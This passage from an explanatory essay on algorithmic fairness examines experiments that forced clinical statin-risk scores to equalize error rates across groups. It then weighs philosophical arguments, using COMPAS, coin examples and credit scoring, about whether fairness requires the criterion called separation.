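| Variation in false positive rates | 0.451 → 0.563 | 0.477 → 0.231 | 0.927 → 0.522 |
| Variation in false negative rates | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.347 → 0.043 |
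| AUC, all patients | 0.773 → 0.742 | 0.773 → 0.743 | 0.773 → 0.694 |
| Brier score, all patients | 0.0143 → 0.0137 | 0.0143 → 0.0138 | 0.0143 → 0.0136 |

Each distance is an average over all pairs of groups. "Variation" is the standard deviation of the groups' error rates at a 7.5% threshold, divided by the mean of those rates.

### How closely the distributions matched

All six distances fell by between 48% and 94%. The small distances that remain can understate gaps at low thresholds, because they are averages over every threshold from 0 to 1 and few patients can have high scores when the base rate is 1.35%. If the whole gap lay at thresholds below 10%, the race groups' true positive rates would have differed in that range by an average of 26 percentage points before the adversarial training and 9 points after. For age, the average gap after training would still be 19 points.

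Some of the improvement may also have come from squeezing everyone's scores closer together, which lowers the earth mover's distance. Pfohl and colleagues did not report a rank-based measure, which would have shown how much of the drop was not due to this squeezing.

The result for race depends heavily on 30,300 patients whose race was unknown. Their base rate was only 0.5%, and the standard model gave them clearly lower scores than everyone else, while the other five groups' scores were already mostly aligned. Pfohl and colleagues say that the training mainly moved the unknown group into line with the rest and disturbed the alignment among the other five. So the average distance between race groups fell mostly because of a group that nobody would set out to protect, and some pairs of named groups may have ended up further apart.

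### Error rates at the guideline threshold

Pfohl and colleagues write that the variation in both error rates was "greatly reduced", but in their table the variation in false positive rates for race rose from 0.451 to 0.563. The same sentence appears in the conference version, where the variation did fall in a different set of patients, so they probably carried it over.

The variation could have risen even if the gaps between the groups shrank. If two groups' false positive rates fall from 2% and 4% to 0.2% and 0.6%, the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.4, but the variation rises from 0.33 to 0.5 because the mean falls faster than the gap. For false negatives, the variation can make a large difference look small. Rates of 90% and 96% have a variation of only 0.03, although the model finds 10% of the events in the first group and 4% in the second. The low figures for false negatives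 could therefore mean that the matched models treated the groups alike, or that they flagged hardly anyone. The tables give the variation but not the rates, so a reader can't tell which.

The 7.5% threshold also didn't suit the length of follow-up. American guidelines at the time applied it to risk over ten years, but the average follow-up was 2.9 years. At a constant rate of events, a 7.5% risk over 2.9 years is equivalent to about 24% over ten, so the experiment tested the models at a far stricter cut-off than the guidelines'. Follow-up also varied between patients, and a longer record gives more time for an event to appear, so Y = 1 did not mean quite the same thing for everyone.

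### AUC and calibration

Separation would make the groups' AUCs equal, but after the model was trained to match racial groups, they still ranged from 0.704 for Asian patients to 0.792 for those in the "other" category. Women and men had almost equal AUCs under the standard model (0.768 and 0.769) but not under the matched model (0.749 and 0.731). Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the test set had only about 24 events among black patients, so their AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.06. Pfohl and colleagues accept that their procedure did not equalize the AUCs.

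The overall AUC fell by about 0.03 for race and gender and by 0.08 for age. A developer who accepted looser matching would probably lose less, because the selection rule favored closer matching and gave no credit for AUC above 0.7.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It fell in all three matched models. Pfohl and colleagues took this as a sign that calibration had improved and that the expected conflict with separation had not appeared, but a lower Brier score doesn't establish either. Giving every patient a score of 1.35% would produce a Brier score of 0.0135 × 0.9865 = 0.0133, which is lower than the scores of all four models. (The test set had around 340 events, so chance could move this benchmark by about 0.0007 either way.) A constant score also satisfies separation perfectly, even though it can't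 distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The Brier scores probably improved because the standard model's predictions were too extreme and the training pulled them towards the average. This improvement is not evidence of calibration within groups. With base rates of 0.6% in the youngest band and 4.0% in the oldest, a score that matched exactly could not be calibrated in both.

### Who gained and who lost

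The conference version gives the error rates themselves. Pfohl and colleagues used 253,547 patients there, 5,886 of whom had an event over an average of 3.4 years. They excluded people on blood pressure drugs instead of people on cholesterol drugs, and they gave the adversary one fixed weight instead of searching for the best. At a threshold of 7.5%, the model matched for age did this:

| Age | Base rate | True positive rate, standard → matched | False positive rate, standard → matched |
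|---|---|---|---|
| 40–55 | 0.95% | 4.8% → 18.3% | 0.7% → 5.7% |
| 55–65 | 2.1% | 20.6% → 25.4% | 4.1% → 6.2% |
| 65–75 | 3.7% | 39.2% → 33.1% | 11.5% → 8.8% |
| 75 and over | 6.7% | 64.9% → 39.3% | 25.1% → 8.1% |

The rates are much closer than before, though the true positive rate in the oldest band is still twice that in the youngest. If each model's rates held for the whole cohort, the standard model would flag about 2,130 of the patients who had an event and 14,500 of those who did not. The matched model would flag about 1,790 and 16,300 respectively, so it would miss more events and recommend more needless treatment.

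A threshold of 7.5% implies that finding one more event is worth about 12 needless treatments. By that standard, matching makes the model worse in both the youngest and oldest bands. In the youngest, the matched model finds 156 more events but adds 6,100 false positives, or 39 for each extra event found. In the oldest, it avoids 4,300 false positives but misses 465 more events, so it avoids only 9 false positives for each extra event missed.

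In this version, the training did little to reduce differences by race. The distance fell slightly among patients without an event, from 0.00749 to 0.00616, and rose slightly among those with one, from 0.0226 to 0.0237. The true positive rate for black patients fell from 38% to 31%. These percentages are consistent with a test set in which 29 black patients had events and the standard model identified 11 of them and the matched model 9, a difference of two patients. Black patients' AUC was almost unchanged, rising from 0.753 to 0.756.

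### Twenty-five more tests

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) looked for the same drawbacks in other data. They used records of 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million people in an American insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute (race and ethnicity, sex, or age).

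They added a penalty to the training objective instead of using an adversary. They tried six penalties, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equality of odds, with one applied to whole score distributions and the other only to averages. They trained with each penalty at ten strengths, from 0.001 to 10.

With few exceptions, the stronger the penalty for violating equality of odds or equal opportunity, the worse the model performed in every group. Calibration within groups usually got worse too. The penalties usually reduced the gaps they targeted, but in the Stanford readmission model, the strongest penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes raised the measured gap from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

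The models without a penalty performed very differently across groups. For readmission at Stanford, the AUC was 0.66 for black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other groups. In this task, only the penalty for demographic parity clearly improved results for black patients, raising their AUC to 0.69. The reason is unclear, and Pfohl and colleagues found this kind of benefit in only a few combinations.

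Two design choices make the results less conclusive. The researchers compared each group with the whole population, and white patients made up 54% of the Stanford group, so white patients' scores were bound to look fairly close to the average. The researchers also warn that using penalties may make fairness look more damaging to performance than imposing equality as a constraint would. Even so, performance fell almost uniformly across three databases, so the losses in the statin experiment are unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

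### Where the statin threshold came from

How many patients will get worse treatment depends on the threshold and what it means, not just on the drop in AUC. Foryciarz (2021), in *The Meaning of Thresholds*, traces the 7.5% cut-off to a committee in 2013. Using numbers from clinical trials, the committee compared how many people must take a statin for ten years to prevent one cardiovascular event with how many must take it to cause one extra case of diabetes. At a ten-year risk of 7.5%, either a moderate or a high dose would prevent more cardiovascular events than it would cause cases of diabetes.

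The two harms would balance at a risk of about 2.5% for a moderate dose and 6% for a high one. The committee also considered a cardiovascular event worse than diabetes, so a strict calculation would set the cut-off even lower. Foryciarz therefore describes 7.5% as closer to expert consensus than to an optimized value. The 2018 guideline added a second cut-off at 20%, above which doctors should consider a high dose.

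Both cut-offs refer to a patient's actual risk. If a score overstates or understates risk, a doctor who follows the guideline will unknowingly treat patients at a different level of risk. Foryciarz wrote this account to supplement an experiment that measured the effect in 25,619 people from six long-running American heart studies. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict ten-year risk, then retrained it with a penalty on differences in error rates at 7.5% and 20% between four groups: black women, black men, other women, and other men.

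By the usual measures the penalty was a success. The standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates at 7.5% fell from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4, and the AUC hardly changed (0.827 to 0.822). But the scores no longer meant what the guideline assumed:

| Score | Actual risk, no penalty | Actual risk, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 43.6% |

The last figure has a 95% interval from 33% to 53%, and even the low end is far above 20%. A doctor using the penalized score would offer statins to people at about half the intended risk. The doctor also might not consider a high dose for people with a 40% chance of a heart attack or stroke, and neither problem would show up in the AUC.

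The researchers also tried the opposite approach, recalibrating the original model separately for each group. At a score of 7.5%, this brought the actual risk overall to within 0.1 percentage points of the score, but the standard deviation of false negative rates across groups rose from 2.0 points to 3.8. An auditor who looked only at error rates would have concluded that the recalibrated model was less fair, although doctors using it would have followed the guideline more closely in every group. Recalibration worked less well at a score of 20%. Black men with that score had an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after, probably because the recalibration sample included few people at such high risk.

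### Net benefit

*Net benefit* combines the two kinds of error in one number, using the threshold to set their relative importance. For a population of N people and a threshold t, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The ratio t/(1 − t) equals 1/k, where k is the relative cost from the clinic's choice of threshold. In the PREVENT data, a threshold of 5% gave 300 true positives and 2,773 false positives among 6,098 people. Each false positive counts for 1/19 of a true positive, so the net benefit is (300 − 146)/6,098, or 25 per 1,000 people. Treating everyone would give 11 per 1,000, and treating nobody zero.

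By the same formula, the Stanford model that matched scores across age bands in the conference version has a net benefit of 1.8 per 1,000 patients at the 7.5% threshold, compared with 3.8 for the standard model. Matching cut the net benefit by about half, although the AUC fell only from 0.793 to 0.743.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made net benefit the main test. The researchers used insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 for people aged 40 to 75 who had no cardiovascular disease and had never been prescribed a statin. This time they predicted risk over ten years. Many people changed insurer, died or started a statin before the ten years were up, so the researchers gave extra weight to comparable people with complete records.

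They also adapted net benefit to statins, assuming that a statin cuts anyone's ten-year risk by 27.5% and does everyone the same harm. If 7.5% is the right cut-off for treatment, that harm must equal the benefit at a 7.5% risk, which is 0.275 × 7.5 = 2.1 percentage points of risk. Treating someone with a 10% risk then gains 2.75 − 2.1 ≈ 0.7 points, and treating someone with a 5% risk loses 0.7.

Without a penalty, true and false positive rates were higher in groups with higher base rates, and both were highest for black patients and lowest for Asian patients. Pfohl and colleagues penalized differences between the groups' score distributions within each outcome, at strengths from 0.01 to 10. As the penalty grew, the gaps in error rates shrank towards zero and the AUC fell steadily in every group.

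The model without a penalty somewhat overestimated risk. A light penalty happened to correct this, so net benefit stayed about the same and perhaps even rose at the 20% threshold. With a heavy penalty, net benefit clearly fell in every group. Scores bunched around the base rate, which overstated the risk of the healthiest patients and understated that of the sickest. This, like the falling Brier scores in the first experiment, happens as a model approaches a constant score.

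Most of the loss came from this miscalibration, and a smaller part came from worse ranking. A clinic could therefore recover most of it by moving each group's threshold to the score at which the group's actual risk was 7.5% or 20%. But when Pfohl and colleagues did this, the error rates differed between groups at least as much as they had without any penalty. With thresholds adjusted this way for both models, the penalized model gave no group more net benefit than the ordinary model at any penalty strength.

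They also tried training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in AUC or in average loss, and focusing training on whichever group the model performed worst on. Some of these methods improved calibration for some groups, but none beat the ordinary model after both had their thresholds adjusted.

This is fairly strong evidence against penalties for unequal error rates in statin prescribing, but it depends on conditions that Pfohl and colleagues state. The records must capture events equally well in every group, a clinic must be free to treat everyone above its threshold, and a given level of risk must justify treatment equally in every group. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, a model can look calibrated against the records and still understate that group's risk. The comparison also takes each model's predictions as given. If a calibrated model predicts poorly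 for one group, that group will benefit less than it could with better data, and adjusting the threshold cannot fix that.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes judging fairness by comparing the net benefit within each group before and after a clinic adopts a model, and trying to raise the lowest one. A clinic that cannot treat everyone who would benefit may have to set thresholds above the ideal, and it can favour the worst-served group by setting that group's threshold closest to the ideal. The clinic would then deliberately use different thresholds for different groups, which separation is meant to make unnecessary. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, build a smooth approximation of net benefit so that developers can train a model on it directly.

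### The guideline since 2026

The 7.5% cut-off used in the statin experiments is now out of date. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline, and its cut-offs apply to PREVENT scores. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), doctors can consider a cholesterol-lowering drug at a ten-year risk of 3% to under 5%, and should consider one at 5% to under 10% after discussing it with the patient.

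The new 3% cut-off is roughly equivalent to the old 7.5% one, because PREVENT gives lower estimates than the Pooled Cohort Equations, according to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026). So the committee has already changed its cut-offs to suit a different score, and in principle it could do the same for a score that satisfied separation. That would correct an error shared by all groups, such as a score of 7.5% when the risk is 4.2%, but it would not help where the same score stands for different risks in different groups, as it must under separation when base rates differ.

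PREVENT scores now also affect how doctors treat patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Prioritizing Health* (2026) sets an LDL cholesterol target of under 70 mg/dL for patients with a risk of 10% or more, and under 100 mg/dL for those between 3% and 10%. Doctors are also supposed to adjust the estimate for factors outside the equations and, in some cases, order a coronary calcium scan. Even if the score satisfied separation, this extra information could make treatment error rates unequal, as the family history did in the earlier example.

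Several clinical studies from 2026 measure fairness without trying to enforce separation. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, distinguish how well a score ranks patients within their own group from how well it ranks them against the wider population. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) develops a group measure of ranking for models that predict when an event will happen, which would suit records like Stanford's, where some patients have much longer follow-up than others. *KAISEN* reports the gap in error rates alongside the calibration error in each group, without claiming that a model can satisfy every criterion at once. It also reports the worst calibration error anywhere on the scale, because an average could hide a failure like the one at 20% in the statin experiment.

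Unequal error rates can still be a useful warning. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, a review of AI in the treatment of arterial disease, cites a study of 109,490 patients in which models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had lower true positive rates for women than for men and tended to underestimate women's risk. Correcting that underestimate would raise women's scores and so narrow the gap in true positive rates, even without a training penalty for unequal error rates.

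## Does fairness require matched scores?

The statin experiments suggest that heavy penalties for unequal error rates can make care worse in every group. A developer might accept that cost if fairness required matched scores. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. People with the same outcome have the same claim to a decision. A defendant who would not reoffend has a claim to go free, and a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack has a claim to the drug.
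2. A person's group should not affect the chance of getting that decision.
3. This holds wherever the decision-maker sets the threshold.

If all three are true, the scores must satisfy separation, meaning that among people with the same outcome, the same share of each group scores above any given threshold.

The COMPAS figures show why the argument appeals to people. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as high risk, and *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reproduces its results. Of the 1,795 black defendants whom police did not rearrest, 805 (44.9%) had a high-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). Among those rearrested, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score.

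Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. A lender that cannot tell good payers from bad ones in a small group may find it cheapest to turn most of the group away, so good payers are refused loans because the lender knows too little about them. If the lender has to give good payers the same chance of a loan in every group, it loses money from its own poor predictions. This gives it a reason to collect better data, which the applicants cannot do.

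### Same outcome or same risk?

Nobody knows the outcome on the day of the decision, so it is not obvious that people's claims should depend on it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that decisions should usually depend on risk instead. On their view, a court should choose the highest risk it can accept and detain every defendant above it, regardless of group. The error rates will then usually differ between groups, even if the court knows everyone's risk exactly.

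Suppose each defendant has either a 10% or a 50% risk of reoffending. The court knows each defendant's risk, and no available evidence could make the estimate more precise. It detains everyone whose risk is above 25%.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk (would reoffend) | 500 (50) | 800 (80) |
| Defendants with a 50% risk (would reoffend) | 500 (250) | 200 (100) |
| False positive rate | 250/700 = 36% | 100/820 = 12% |
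| True positive rate | 250/300 = 83% | 100/180 = 56% |

Any two defendants with the same risk get the same decision. Yet a defendant who would not reoffend is three times as likely to go to jail in group a as in group b, because more of group a's non-reoffenders have a 50% risk. Economists call this *infra-marginality*. Whether the court applies a single standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far from the margin, and on which side.

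The court would have to give up its single standard to equalize both error rates. A threshold of 25% implies that a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention. By that weighting, the least harmful rule with equal error rates detains all of group b's 50%-risk defendants and 17% of its 10%-risk defendants, but only 76% of group a's 50%-risk defendants, chosen by lot. The true positive rate is then 63% and the false positive rate 27% in both groups. But needless detentions rise from 350 to 411, and the number of future offenders detained falls from 350 to 303.

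Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% is the right threshold for everyone, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to use 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (They print these two numbers the other way round, which must be a slip because they then call the white threshold too strict and the black one too lenient.) White defendants would then go to jail at risks that society had decided to tolerate. If violent crime mostly harms the offender's own community, releasing dangerous black defendants would harm black communities.

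A group's false positive rate can also fall for reasons that help nobody. Suppose police start arresting people in group a for minor drug offences, and 300 of them reach the court, none with any risk of reoffending. The court releases them all. The group's false positive rate falls from 36% (250 in 700) to 25% (250 in 1,000), even though the extra arrests have left the group worse off.

A defender of separation can reply that a person's "risk" depends on what the decision-maker chooses to find out. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example. A bank that ignores income and credit history and looks only at an applicant's neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and a single threshold, yet still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. They answer that the bank should use the best available estimates of risk. But even those estimates may produce more false positives in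 one group, as they do among group a's harmless defendants in the invented court. This is a real inequality, though it is hard to say that the court wronged those defendants if it had no way to tell that they were harmless.

Both sides have reason to want better predictions. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from a single threshold on true risk. It proves that, for well-behaved data and within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less. Better evidence may also narrow the gaps in error rates, though not always by much. Suppose new evidence lets the court split the 50%-risk defendants in each group into halves with risks of 10% and 90%. The gap in false positive rates falls from 24 percentage points to 2, but the gap in true positive rates falls only from 28 to 25.

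### People with coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates can differ without any unfairness even when base rates are equal, so unequal base rates may not fully explain these conflicts. In his example, each person randomly receives a coin and a place in room A or room B. Each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It ignores the room, and nobody could make better predictions.

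| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Number landing heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The score fails both balance conditions, so it also fails separation. Hedden shows that this example violates ten of eleven statistical criteria, all except calibration within groups. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, as it seems to be, none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

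Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that a coin's label describes that one coin, whereas a tool such as COMPAS predicts what a defendant will do from the records of similar people. They consider these morally different kinds of prediction, so a condition that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for people. Hedden's second version of the example partly anticipates this objection. It takes any real behaviour, such as reoffending, and a score that gives each person's true probability of it, and assigns people to the two rooms at random. The score can again fail separation without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But this version assumes that the score is right about each individual, and Hertweck and her coauthors doubt that records of similar people can provide such a score.

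The example is also very unlikely to arise by chance. If 40 people with these coins went at random to two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this arrangement would be about one in 138 billion. Smaller gaps would be common in rooms of 20 but rare in rooms of 20,000, because chance would give two large rooms nearly the same mix of coins. A large gap between big social groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance, and some possible explanations involve unfairness.

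Hedden's coin example is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires separation, but its implications for race or sex are limited. He accepts that race, unlike the rooms in his example, affects people's circumstances and behaviour, and that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness even though they don't amount to it. He also argues that the algorithm may be the wrong place to correct an injustice. If a congestion charge hurts poor drivers, a city could keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate score alone and change the bail rules or pay reparations. He acknowledges that the companies that build scores usually have no power to do either.

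### False positives as grounds for complaint

Long disputes the premise that people with the same outcome should face the same chance of error in every group. With calibrated scores and unequal base rates, equal false positive rates generally require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, whatever is at stake. If a high COMPAS score brought a cash grant instead of jail, equal false positive rates would still require a higher threshold for black defendants, which would deprive some of them of a benefit. Long argues that a threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. If detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities, that harm, not the difference in base rates, may justify a higher threshold for them.

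In one of Long's examples, the leader of a caving trip estimates people's height from their stride and excludes those who are probably over six feet tall. A given stride implies the same chance of being too tall for men and women. The rule wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men who would fit, but only 20 of the 100 women who would. This seems harmless, probably in part because the men who fit tend to be closer to six feet than the women who fit. A yes-or-no outcome puts someone who is five feet tall in the same category as someone who is five feet eleven. If people with the same recorded outcome can differ this much, it is less clear that they all have the same claim.

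In another example, a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section 80% of the Bs are correct. Two of the 20 A papers in section 1 therefore get a B, a false positive rate of 10%, compared with four of the 10 in section 2, a rate of 40%. According to Long, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B cannot complain about this difference, because the false positive rate does not measure a student's risk of error.

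There is more reason for suspicion than the 80% figure suggests, because it covers only the Bs. Of the teacher's As, 18 of 20 are right in section 1 (90%) but only 6 of 10 in section 2 (60%). If the teacher's mistakes depended only on which grade a paper deserved, the same share of papers that deserved an A would get a B in both sections. The shares are 10% and 40%, so something else must explain the difference. Perhaps the A papers in section 2 are closer to the borderline, which would not be the teacher's fault, or perhaps the teacher expects less of section 2. The unequal rates give the student a good reason to ask whether the teacher was unfair, but they don't prove it.

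*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) argues that calibration is a poor measure of fair treatment because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which shows how a tool balances the two kinds of mistake. For COMPAS, the ratio is 44.9/28.0 = 1.6 for black defendants and 23.5/47.7 = 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman does not think that unequal ratios are unfair in themselves, but they suggest that something may be wrong, such as biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice.

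The ratio is as sensitive to the distribution of risk as the error rates are, which weakens this evidence. In the invented court, the ratios are 2.1 in group a and 0.3 in group b, although the court knows everyone's risk and applies a single threshold. Belief and action are also hard to separate once decisions depend on scores. If a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would in effect be using a lower threshold for black defendants. Long therefore considers calibration necessary for fairness when errors are equally bad for everyone. Hellman has a stronger case for improving predictions, including by using race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones, and a model that ignores race cannot learn the difference.

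The premise about thresholds applies more narrowly. Unequal error rates at an unused threshold harm nobody, so a court with a fixed cut-off has little reason to match the rest of the score distribution across groups. The premise makes more sense as a precaution for developers who, like the makers of PREVENT, don't know how others will use their score. Even then, equal error rates at every shared threshold are of little use if fairness requires different thresholds because errors harm some groups more than others.

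### Who pays for matching

The credit study by Hardt and colleagues shows how strong a lender's incentive to predict better could be. Moving from equal opportunity to equality of odds cut the lender's profit from 92.8% to 80.2% of the maximum, because the lender could no longer benefit from its more accurate predictions for white applicants. The lender could earn the same 80.2% with a score that satisfied separation.

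Under equal opportunity, predicting badly for a small group costs the lender in proportion to the group's size, so the lender may decide that better data isn't worth buying. Under equality of odds, bad predictions for even a tiny group reduce profits on every loan applicant, so the lender has a much stronger reason to improve them. But Hardt and colleagues note that the lender also lends more cautiously in the meantime, so good payers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

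Corbett-Davies and Goel object that false positive rates can differ between groups even when a score is equally informative about both. In their violent-crime model, the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They also showed that a developer could equalize the rates by making predictions worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger blocks and gave everyone in a block its average risk. As the scores moved towards the average, fewer black defendants exceeded the 25% threshold for detention, and the false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57. At that point, the black defendants still detained were hardly riskier than those released.

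This trick would not work under full separation, because spoiling the score for one group lowers that group's whole ROC curve, and the developer would have to spoil the other group's score to match. So the incentive argument is stronger for separation than for equal false positive rates alone. But separation can still penalize a clinic that has neglected neither group, because the loss it causes depends on base rates as well as on the quality of prediction. The three-valued score predicted equally well in both groups, yet equal error rates raised the clinic's loss by 22% when a missed event was twice as bad as a needless treatment.

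Matching is hardest to defend when it makes predictions worse for one group and helps nobody in the other, as when the clinic flipped the test's results at random. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A weaker requirement than separation can still cause it. *On Fairness and Calibration* proves that a developer who keeps scores calibrated and equalizes a single error rate can do no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

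Hardt and colleagues reply that a developer should always consider collecting better data first and adjust the finished score only when that is no longer possible. This advice is sensible but does not help a patient whose clinic cannot get better data.

Whether a group loses from matching can depend on who decides how bad each kind of error is. With the three-valued score, a clinic that thinks a missed event is twice as bad as a needless treatment would choose a threshold of 0.8 for group b. With a common threshold of 0.4, it would find 60 more of the group's positives and needlessly treat 240 more people. This is a loss by the clinic's standards, because 60 × 2 is less than 240, but a gain if the members of group b think a missed event is five times as bad, because 60 × 5 is more than 240.

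Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, makes a related criticism of fairness research in general, arguing that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. The credit study has this limitation, since it measures what each criterion costs the lender but not how a refused loan or a default affects the borrower. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That may be too strong for a clinic that treats every patient above a fixed threshold, but it fits a court where judges are free to ignore the score.

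### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Tests of separation use the recorded outcome, which may not be the one that matters. Courts want to prevent crime, but they mostly have records of arrests. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, and the score is high for 80% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so it satisfies separation for reoffending. Suppose also that police arrest 80% of reoffenders in group a but only 40% in group b, regardless of their scores.

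| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, counting arrests | 192/240 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 188/760 = 25% | 284/880 = 32% |
| Arrest rate among high scorers | 192/380 = 51% | 96/380 = 25% |
| True reoffending rate among high scorers | 240/380 = 63% | 240/380 = 63% |

An auditor who used arrests to measure reoffending would conclude that the score was unfair to group b, because more of that group's reoffenders escape arrest and those with high scores count as false positives. A developer who tried to close the gap in false positives might lower group b's scores or raise group a's, even though police already arrest group a's offenders twice as often as group b's.

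Checking calibration would lead to the same mistake, because a high score corresponds to twice the arrest rate in group a. Biased records are therefore a problem for both criteria. Corbett-Davies and Goel call them perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, since the racial mix of people arrested for it is close to the mix victims report. Arrests for drug offences are much less reliable, because police are more likely to arrest black and Hispanic people than white people for the same offences. Hardt and colleagues likewise tell developers to choose reliable outcomes, and point out that all supervised learning needs them.

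An outcome may be a poor basis for people's claims even if it is recorded perfectly. Suppose some borrowers default because employers discriminated against them. A lender with perfect foresight would refuse all of them and still satisfy separation. Whether this is fair depends on whether it is right to hold the default against them, which no one can determine from the error rates. The premise that people with the same outcome have the same claim is more convincing in medicine, where a patient who will have a heart attack needs treatment whatever the cause.

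### Two explanations for the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues show that separation can fail to distinguish two situations that seem morally different. The first is their artificial example of an outcome plus random noise, with groups and outcomes coded as −1 and 1. In both, an outcome of 1 means default on a loan.

In the first situation, the lender knows the language each borrower speaks at home, X₁, and the borrower's record of recent financial trouble, X₂. The language reveals the borrower's group exactly. The record is the outcome plus noise, so it satisfies separation. But the most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, which uses language to adjust everyone's risk. This score gives two borrowers with the same record, X₂ = 0.5, default risks of 95% and 27% because they speak different languages, which most people would call profiling.

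In the second situation, the lender knows X₃, which measures how low each borrower's income is. Group affects income, and income alone determines the chance of default. The most accurate score is X₃, but it fails separation. To satisfy separation, the lender has to subtract the borrower's group (1 or −1) from X₃. Here the matched score openly discriminates, because two borrowers with the same income (X₃ = 1.5) and the same 95% default risk get scores of 0.5 and 2.5.

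Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that an auditor would see exactly the same data in both situations. If R is the most accurate score, the joint distribution in the first situation is

$$P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(R \mid A, Y),$$

because group affects the outcome, and the two together determine the distribution of the score. In the second it is

$$P(A)\,P(R \mid A)\,P(Y \mid R),$$

because group affects income, and income affects the outcome. In the first situation, the odds of default given R and A work out as e^{2R}, which does not depend on A. The first product can therefore be rewritten as the second. The matched score is R − A in both situations, so it has the same distribution too.

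No test that uses only the score, the group and the outcome can tell the two situations apart. In both, the most accurate score fails separation, even when it is based on income, and meets the requirement of equal risk at each score, even when it is based on language. Access to the features would not necessarily help, since all three features could exist together, with X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂. The auditor would need to know what the features mean and what causes what.

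Hardt and colleagues offer some defence of matching even in the second situation. Group has a correlation of 0.76 with default but 0.83 with the most accurate score. The score therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups, and subtracting the group makes the lender bear the cost. Still, they conclude that neither unfairness nor fairness can be proved by checking whether a score satisfies equality of odds. Smola and Smola prove a related general result. If two groups' features differ in any way, a score can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate another. Not every violation matters morally, as the coins show, so the theorem limits what a checklist can certify but does not show that every score is unfair.

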